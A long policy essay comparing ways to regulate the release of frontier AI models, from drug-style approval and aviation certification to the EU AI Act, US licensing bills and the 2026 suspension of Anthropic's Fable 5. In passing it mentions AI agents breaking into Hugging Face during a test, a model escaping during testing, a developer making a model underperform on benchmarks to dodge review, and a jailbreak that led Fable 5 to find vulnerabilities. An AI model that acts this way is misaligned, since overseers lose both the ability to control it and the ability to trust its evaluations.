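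Finally, drug regulators compare benefits with risks. They may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because the disease is worse. AI Now wants AI companies to provide evidence of benefits too, instead of assuming that anything new is useful. For a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to add up the value of writing computer programs, answering medical questions and thousands of other uses. It would also have to weigh benefits to some people against harm to others, whereas a drug's benefits and harms usually fall on the same patient. Article 55 avoids this problem because it requires providers to reduce risks but not to show that their models are useful.

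### What a regulator needs to know

An approval regime works only if the regulator knows who is developing products and can see their tests. In medicine, patents, hospitals and research funders help provide this information. Doctors and insurers can also refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug, which gives the public some protection if the regulator makes a mistake. Carpenter worries that small laboratories could develop dangerous AI models without anyone noticing. But training the largest models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, and a regulator could watch those companies closely. Article 52 already addresses part of this problem in the EU by requiring providers to notify the Commission of models above the threshold.

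Requiring approval only before release would also miss some dangers that drug regulators control earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about releasing models wouldn't have stopped them. The closest equivalent in medicine to a rule covering such tests is the permission a company needs before human trials. A rejected drug usually goes unused, but thieves could steal the weights of a rejected model and run it, so the provider would still need strong cybersecurity.

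Carpenter concludes that the greatest obstacles to approving AI models are enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. He leaves the option open, suggesting that governments could first require companies to register and report on their models, see what evidence this produces, and then decide whether to go further. The AI Act and the Code already provide much of that first stage.

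### Approving a harmful product or blocking a safe one

A regulator can err by approving a product that it should have kept off the market, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have done good. Carpenter and Ting give an example of each in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist suggested in a disputed memo that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics cite heart drugs called beta-blockers as an example of the second error. One critic estimated that the late arrival of a single beta-blocker had caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find this estimate plausible but note that the critic used no rigorous statistical method.

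They analyse these mistakes as a game between a company and a regulator. The company knows more about its product at first, but both see the results of any experiments. In this example, with numbers invented to fit their model, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator wants an expected quality of at least 0.39. A strong product starts with an expected quality of 3/8, as if it had already passed three of eight tests, and a weak product starts at 2/8. Each new test adds one to the bottom of the fraction, and a success also adds one to the top.

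| Product | Before testing | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3/8 = 0.38 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Weak | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

Without a regulator, the company would sell either product untested, because in this model it makes money from any quality above zero. With a regulator, it has to test. After one success, the strong product is good enough and the weak one isn't, but the regulator can't tell them apart.

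Suppose companies submit both strong and weak products after one successful test. If half of all products are strong at the start, the average expected quality of those submitted is 0.40, and the regulator approves them all, including the weak ones. If only a third are strong, the average is 0.38, so the regulator rejects even the strong ones. A second success would make both kinds acceptable, but the company would have to pay for another test and patients would have to wait.

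A company decides what to test and submit with the regulator's likely decision in mind. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of an approval step's effect, because companies may improve or abandon their worst products before the regulator can reject them. The same would probably be true of AI models if they needed approval.

Critics of the FDA say that its officials worry too much about approving bad drugs. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, argues that the press attacks the agency and Congress investigates when it approves a harmful drug, but patients rarely find out when it blocks a drug that would have helped them. His argument is reported in *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, a blog post from the think tank NCPA. Carpenter places less blame on officials. According to Harvard Magazine, he attributes the flaws to laws meant to balance safety with prompt approval.

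Under Article 55, the provider makes the release decision, and its incentives point the other way. Suppose Tarn's new model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cause €20 billion of damage, and three more weeks of testing would find and fix it. The expected damage is

0.01 × €20 billion = €200 million

Waiting would cost Tarn €90 million in profit and cost its customers, say, €60 million in benefits. The total of €150 million is less than the expected damage, so Tarn should wait. But if Tarn would pay only €1 billion of the damage through fines and lawsuits, its own expected loss would be €10 million, so it would make more money by releasing the model at once.

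If the public would blame an official for the damage but not for the delay, the official might make the opposite mistake. If the chance of a flaw were only 0.1%, the expected damage would be €20 million, which is too little to justify waiting, but the official would still have a reason to insist on it. Moving the decision from the provider to a regulator would therefore replace a tendency to release too early with a tendency to wait too long.

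Which tendency is worse depends on the product. According to a study cited by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective treatment. The study's best figure for pancreatic cancer, which kills almost all patients with advanced disease, was 27.9%, because these patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. Few users of a general-purpose model are in that position, since they can usually keep using the previous model for a few weeks. If the provider publishes a dangerous model's weights, nobody can reverse the mistake. These are good reasons to accept some delay for the most dangerous models, but not for every chatbot update.

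### Delay, cost, competition and free speech

In *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, objects to delays in drug approval. It gives the example of misoprostol, which the FDA approved more than three years after other industrialised countries did. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so with even a ten-month review, a model could be obsolete before its release.

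Defenders of an approval step can reply that drug approval is slow mainly because a drug's effects on people take months or years to appear. Many model tests take days or weeks, and the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An AI regulator with enough qualified staff could therefore work much faster than the FDA. If it had too few, companies would have to wait, and some would release their models elsewhere first.

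Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-phase drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. AI Now also says that the FDA's requirements limit competition. An established AI company might welcome an approval step that its smaller rivals couldn't afford.

Dunlop replied in the interview with Hendrix that training a leading model may already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so few small companies can compete anyway. He added that the EMA has an office that helps small and medium-sized companies with the rules and may reduce their fees. His co-author Merlin Stein cited an estimate that the AI Act's rules for the most capable models would cost less than 2%, but did not say of what. He acknowledged that those rules were lighter than the FDA's.

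Their replies are reasonable for a rule that applies only above a very high computing threshold. They would no longer be convincing if training became cheap enough for many small companies to build models above that threshold. But according to Carpenter, approval would then also be harder to enforce, because the regulator would have more companies to watch.

Approval might also help small companies by making customers more willing to try their products. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines whether approval raises consumers' initial confidence in products. A little-known company would have more to gain from that confidence than Google would.

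Large companies could also gain influence over the regulator. Company fees fund about half of the FDA's budget, and AI Now warns that the agency has to account to the companies regularly for its spending. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioids while working for companies that sold them. An AI regulator would face a similar problem, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. The Commission already depends on these people to some extent, but the companies would have more to gain from influencing it under an approval regime.

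In the United States, an approval requirement could also conflict with the right to free speech. Courts there are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, and a company could argue that publishing a model's weights is speech. AI Now treats this as an open question and suggests that a rule about selling a product may be legally safer than one about marketing it. A rule about access to a paid service would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing files. The objection is weaker in the EU, where the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression but allows proportionate limits on it.

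### What Article 55 could borrow

The EU could adopt several parts of drug approval without making the Commission approve each model. The table shows what each change would require.

| Part of drug approval | Equivalent for AI models | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints agreed before a trial | The provider discusses its tests and limits with the AI Office before final testing, then keeps to them | A revised Code |
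| A 30-day wait before human trials | The provider sends the full Model Report 30 days before release | A revised Code; an amendment to the Act for a general power to object |
| Comparison with an approved product | The provider compares each "similarly safe" model with the last one that had a full assessment | A revised Code |
| Publication of the regulator's analysis | The AI Office publishes a summary of its view of each Model Report | A decision by the AI Office, within the limits of confidentiality |
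| The maker's burden of proof | A provider can't release a model until it has shown the AI Office that the risks are acceptable | An amendment to the Act |

Setting the tests and limits in advance would prevent Tarn from raising its limit after a bad result. The AI Office wouldn't have to approve the limit, but it could object before Tarn had spent money on testing and announced a release date.

The 30-day wait would make the biggest difference. Officials would have the full report before the release, instead of on the day or later, so they could ask questions, consult the scientific panel and tell the provider what worried them. This wouldn't be a deployment gate, because the provider could release the model if it heard nothing. The FDA's rule for human trials works the same way, except that the FDA can order the company not to begin. The Commission could rely only on its emergency power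 against providers that appear to have broken the Act.

A revised Code would bind only the companies that signed it, and some might leave if it became much stricter. The EU would have to amend the Act to impose the wait on every provider.

The AI Office would also need more staff. It had 145 employees in July 2026, while the FDA had around 18,000 in 2022. Most of the FDA's work has nothing to do with new drugs, though, and Stein doesn't think an AI regulator would need nearly as many people. If several providers sent in long reports in the same month, the AI Office might not finish reading them within 30 days.

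## Proposals to license frontier models or forbid unsafe releases

People who want more control over AI releases than Article 55 provides have proposed three main approaches, and most of the detailed proposals are American. Licensing would require a company to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, or even before training it. An industry-backed vetting body would test models before release, but at first could not block them. A statutory ban would make it illegal to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but would not require companies to get permission before a release.

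### Licences to release and licences to train

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for licensing. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that companies struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread quickly. It said that voluntary certification would probably not be enough, and that governments could instead let an authority punish companies that break safety standards, or license "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI".

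The EU chose the first option. Providers don't need a licence, but the Commission can fine them. The Code of Practice contains versions of the paper's four minimum standards: thorough risk assessment, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release.

A licence to deploy would let a company train any model it likes and give the regulator a finished model to test. Under a licence to develop, the regulator would have to decide before anyone knows what the model can do, so it could judge only the company's plans, forecasts and security. But a licence to develop can cover theft of the weights and the model's escape during testing, which can happen before any release. It also applies before the company has spent hundreds of millions on training and has a strong incentive to sell the result.

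Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as an option and warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly. They acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to use in a law.

In September 2023 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a short framework that called for licensing. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they test the models before release, manage the risks and report incidents. The framework didn't specify what test results a model would need.

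Two years later the same senators introduced a less demanding bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, a testing programme at the Department of Energy would include classified tests and attempts to get round the systems' safeguards. Developers would have to take part and, according to LegisTrack, hand over code, training data and weights on request. The central clause, which Congress.wiki reproduces, prohibits anyone from deploying such a system without meeting these duties. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment.

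Developers avoid this ban by taking part in the programme, whatever the results. Suppose the department found that a model built by Tarn, the invented company, could break into electricity networks. Tarn could still release the model legally if it had joined the programme and supplied what officials asked for. The department would send Tarn a report on the risks and use the findings to propose stronger oversight to Congress.

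A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. That minimum, $7 million a week, is modest for Tarn, which makes €30 million a week from its new model, but the clause sets no maximum. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft of a broad federal AI law also includes a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, lists certification and licensing rules among the draft's possible problems.

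### Salvador's certification process

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a full five-step approval process for any model whose planned training exceeds a high computing threshold. The process is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft.

1. The company applies before training. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will develop.
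2. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then authorises the training.
3. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator draws up the "Certification Basis", an itemised list of requirements for legal release. The company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. After training, the company has to show through these experiments that the model meets the requirements, and the regulator has to be satisfied with the evidence.
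5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

Under the Code, Tarn set a limit of two successful attacks in 100 and released its model after testers succeeded once. In Salvador's process, the regulator might instead require 95% confidence that attackers get round the safeguards in fewer than 2% of attempts. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts would be

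0.98^*n*

This falls below 5% at *n* = 149, so Tarn would need 149 attempts without a success, or 236 if the testers succeeded once. It would know the requirement before it had any final results, and couldn't relax it after a bad round.

Salvador argues that AI suits this kind of regulation because few companies can afford to train the most capable models and they all develop them in roughly the same stages. The aviation record is also encouraging, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA can draw on decades of accidents when it decides what to require of an aircraft. *Certified Safe* describes the lack of a specific and complete list of requirements for AI, and of reliable experiments to test them, as major challenges. Much of the groundwork for approval would therefore have to come first, and the paper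 urgently recommends improving evaluations, starting to define when a model is ready for release, and getting better at tracking large-scale computing.

Another challenge is that companies may deploy models without authorization, including internally. Once Tarn has trained a model, it can use it for its own research without selling it to anyone. Salvador therefore recommends regulating models from early development until well after release.

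### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest of the American bills would require both a licence to develop advanced AI and approval before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Each qualifying model would also need separate approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

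The bill's summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on at least 10^25 operations, almost the same threshold as the AI Act's. American companies would therefore need permission for roughly the same models that Article 55 lets them release on their own judgement. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of the department could adjust the threshold and would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure.

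The department could also order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or shut it down. Companies could lose their authorisation, and some people who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, compares these prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

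That summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might meet this definition. The press release announcing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The definition matters because no company could get approval for a system that met it, however good its safeguards.

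Another difficulty is that the pause would end only when the department was ready, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by not funding the department, or the president could do so by not staffing it.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' success in the November elections improved its prospects, but Wilkins doubts whether the party's moderates will support it. President Trump, who opposes sweeping federal oversight, could also veto it. In November the bill was still in committee.

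### Vetting bodies with industry support

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. He cited as an example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would pay for the body. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

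The plan has two stages. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and could release a model even if the results were alarming. Once the testing had proved effective, frontier models "would be required to pass it to be deployed in the US market", as SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis. Whether the testing had proved effective would be open to dispute, and companies that did badly in the voluntary stage would have a reason to claim that the tests weren't ready.

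The body would identify frontier models by their results on a set of benchmarks. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that the body would also encourage these models' developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and secure their systems. Start-ups and universities working on less capable models would be exempt. In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said the approach "could be ratcheted up" if necessary, even to a coordinated slowdown among the leading companies.

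Three days after his proposal appeared, Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, would give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. The companies wanted a more predictable process after the government had intervened in several releases. But the plan was still under discussion, Trump hadn't reviewed it, and nobody had settled what tests the regulator would use or who would pay for it.

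The SEC looks like an odd choice because it regulates financial markets and both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held. Fortune (2026) explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. FINRA's power also depends on a law that makes most brokers join, and an AI body would probably need a similar law before it could stop a release. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that the choice of institution "was never the hard part". An organisation like FINRA could coordinate the companies reasonably well, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

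Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a stronger regulator than Hassabis does. In an essay in June he proposed compulsory outside audits for models above a computing threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Coin Insider quotes him as writing that the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Blocking suggests a decision before release, while reversing resembles the Commission's recall power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the two men differ on timing and authority. Amodei's proposed federal agency could block releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with a voluntary review run by an industry-funded body.

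### A ban on unreasonable releases

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden certain releases but would not have created an approval step. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer could not have made such a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have judged this risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who judged it wrongly.

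American courts often judge whether someone acted reasonably by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. On that approach, releasing a model without the precaution is unreasonable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the harm and *L* its size. In the example from the section on drug approval, *B* is €150 million and *P* × *L* is €200 million, so it would be unreasonable for Tarn to skip the three extra weeks of testing. A court would therefore count harm to the public that Tarn might leave out of its own calculation. It would also have to estimate *P*, which is just as hard for a judge as for a regulator.

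Tarn couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had followed its own criteria, so the ban would have added an explicit prohibition, absent from Article 55, on releasing a model that is too dangerous. But the penalties were modest. For a first violation, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If Tarn had spent €300 million on that, it would pay at most €30 million, or one week's profit, though a court could also award damages and order Tarn to stop.

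Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models.

New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. It also sets up a state office to oversee developers.

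The result is close to California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes the framework and decides whether to release the model. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which can expose a company that ignores its framework but do not serve as approval to release a model.

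Congress could replace some of these state duties. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and introduce binding federal audits for the largest developers (Your AI Reference, 2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

### What von der Leyen backed

The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendation that regulators approve general-purpose models would go well beyond current EU law. It also goes further than what Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said about AI safety in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, says that she backed AI companies' calls for a "pause", but the remarks it quotes are milder. She said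 that the companies' chief executives "tell us that it is time to slow down" on models that can improve themselves, and that Europe should be equally clear.

She proposed inviting the main companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, and working with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom on model evaluation, verification and security. As reported, she didn't propose a licence, an approval step or a compulsory slowdown. The companies would decide how much to slow down, as they already decide under Article 55 when to release a model.

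### Objections to licensing

Companies might capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. The FAA, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The body Hassabis proposed would depend on money from the companies it tested, though its independent majority would offer some protection. The Hawley–Blumenthal framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules. Supporters of licensing can also point out that the conflict of interest is greater under Article 55, because the company that profits from a release decides whether it goes ahead.

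A government with the power to approve models could also use it politically, by favouring its allies or demanding changes unrelated to safety. TechCentral reports critics' concern that the Hassabis plan would leave "Washington's hand on the switch". Published requirements and a right of appeal would make this harder. Salvador's itemised list would help too, because an official refusing approval would have to identify the requirement that the model had failed to meet.

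Licensing could also concentrate the market. Established companies could more easily afford a review, and they might keep selling their existing models during a pause like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, while newcomers had nothing to sell. Exempting less capable models, as Hassabis proposes, would protect most small developers but do little for a newcomer trying to build a frontier model. Salvador treats regulatory cost as a serious challenge for this reason and recommends research on how to reduce it.

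On the other hand, a rule that applies to every company makes delay less costly. If only Tarn waits 30 days, it loses about €130 million in profit and perhaps some customers. Fewer customers will leave if its competitors have to wait too. This addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but only for companies the regulator can reach. Foreign competition is a reasonable concern, because an American licence would not slow down a company in Beijing that didn't need the American market. According to Eastland and Cook, Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed the rise of a competitive Chinese model, Kimi K3, on America "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval. A single model is weak evidence for his claim, especially since no general approval requirement existed.

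Computing thresholds also go out of date. Salvador reports that the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that first covers only the leading models soon covers ordinary ones too. Better methods also let companies build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below the thresholds in both the AI Act and Sanders and Casar's bill.

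A regulator can adjust the threshold, as that bill and the AI Act allow, but raising it to exclude ordinary models would also exclude more of the dangerous models that need less computation. Hassabis's benchmarks measure ability more directly. They work for a licence to release a model but not for a licence to train one, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. A developer could also make its model do badly on the benchmarks to avoid a review. Salvador would start with computation and look for a better filter over time.

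The case for approval is strongest for models with published weights, since a recall can't recover the copies. The Hassabis plan covers both open and closed models. Critics object that approval would hold back research and favour companies that sell access to closed models. If the regulator approved open models only when it judged the risk acceptable without safeguards, it would probably reject some that are useful and rarely misused. The regulator also couldn't do much about foreign models. ITPro notes that the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign companies to take part is access to the American market. A Chinese company that publishes its weights for free may not need that access, and people in the United States could still download the files.

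The table compares these designs on the four parts of a deployment gate. It leaves out the Bessent plan because none of the four parts had been settled when Bloomberg described it.

| Design | Is release forbidden by default? | Must the developer prove safety? | Who sets the criterion? | Who decides on release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to deploy, as in Anderljung and colleagues | Yes | Normally | The regulator | The regulator |
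| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Yes, without a licence | Partly, by meeting the licence conditions | The oversight body, within the law | The oversight body, by granting or refusing the company's licence |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Yes, until the developer meets its testing and disclosure duties | No | Nobody sets a pass mark | The developer, once it has met those duties |
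| Salvador's certification | Yes, and so is training | Yes | The regulator | The regulator |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, and so is development | Yes | Congress and the new department | The new department |
| Hassabis plan, voluntary stage | No | No | The standards body, for its own tests | The developer |
| Hassabis plan, compulsory stage | Yes | Yes, by passing the tests | The standards body | The standards body |
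| Amodei's federal agency | Unclear | Yes, through outside audits | The government | The agency can block or reverse a release |
| SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act | Only if the risk is unreasonable | No, the state has to prove its case | The legislature, then the courts | The developer, with court action possible |
| SB 53, SB 315 and the final RAISE Act | No | No | Mainly the developer | The developer |
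| Article 55 with the Code | Not by the Act; the Code forbids release until the provider finds the risks acceptable | Partly, by justifying its decision to the AI Office | The provider | The provider, with Commission action possible |

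## What happened when the United States held models back in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government kept two companies' frontier models from the public, although Congress had passed none of the licensing proposals. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Officials improvised this control over releases without a published standard or a settled procedure.

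### From drug approval to voluntary review

Interest in government vetting grew after Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their sale. The article added that the United States had no legal authority to require such reviews.

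Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described something much stricter. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported him saying that models which might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". That would be a full deployment gate, whereas the plan in the New York Times did not include a power to refuse release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review would help to design it.

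The White House moved away from Hassett's version. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a draft Trump walked away from in May gave the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is voluntary and allows up to 30 days. It works as follows:

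- The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

Section 3 of the order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't rely on it to sue if officials kept a model longer than 30 days.

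The benchmark determines which models the government looks at, not which ones are safe enough to release. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations does the same, but that figure is public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* adds that it contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, one of the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks.

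Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments. Tech Policy Press objected that a model has not passed a safety review just because the NSA has examined it first. The NSA has its own uses for a model that can break into computers, so it isn't a disinterested judge of whether such a model should exist.

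The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. Both of the government's interventions came before that date.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

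The legal basis was export control, which governments normally use to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export control powers of its kind. The available accounts give few details of the exact rule. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces the directive to an export classification introduced in January 2025, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers only to "national security authorities". The directive covered only foreigners, but in practice it also determined whether Americans could use the models.

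The government never published the criterion that Fable 5 had failed. According to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, suspending Fable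 5 did little to keep this help from attackers, who could get it from other models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government hasn't published an assessment that anyone could check it against.

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, controlled the models' return. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That goal is much vaguer than a safety test and could cover demands unrelated to safety.

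The published changes are to the safeguards, not the underlying model. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops it in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

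Even 99% leaves room for argument about how much is enough. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.99^*n*

which passes 50% at *n* = 69. Real attackers might do worse, because Anthropic monitors suspicious use and says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But without a published limit, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the government wanted 99%, would have accepted 95%, or cared more about something else.

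Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, share information about jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. The Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Licensing authorities often attach conditions like these.

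Anthropic complied with the directive but objected that one narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. It still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair and technically grounded process set out in statute.

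This was a recall, because the models had already been on sale for three days. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and nobody had stopped the release. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Other companies could infer what might happen if they refused a similar request.

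### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series consists of Sol, the most capable model, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI planned to release the series to the public on 26 June but instead announced a limited preview. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request.

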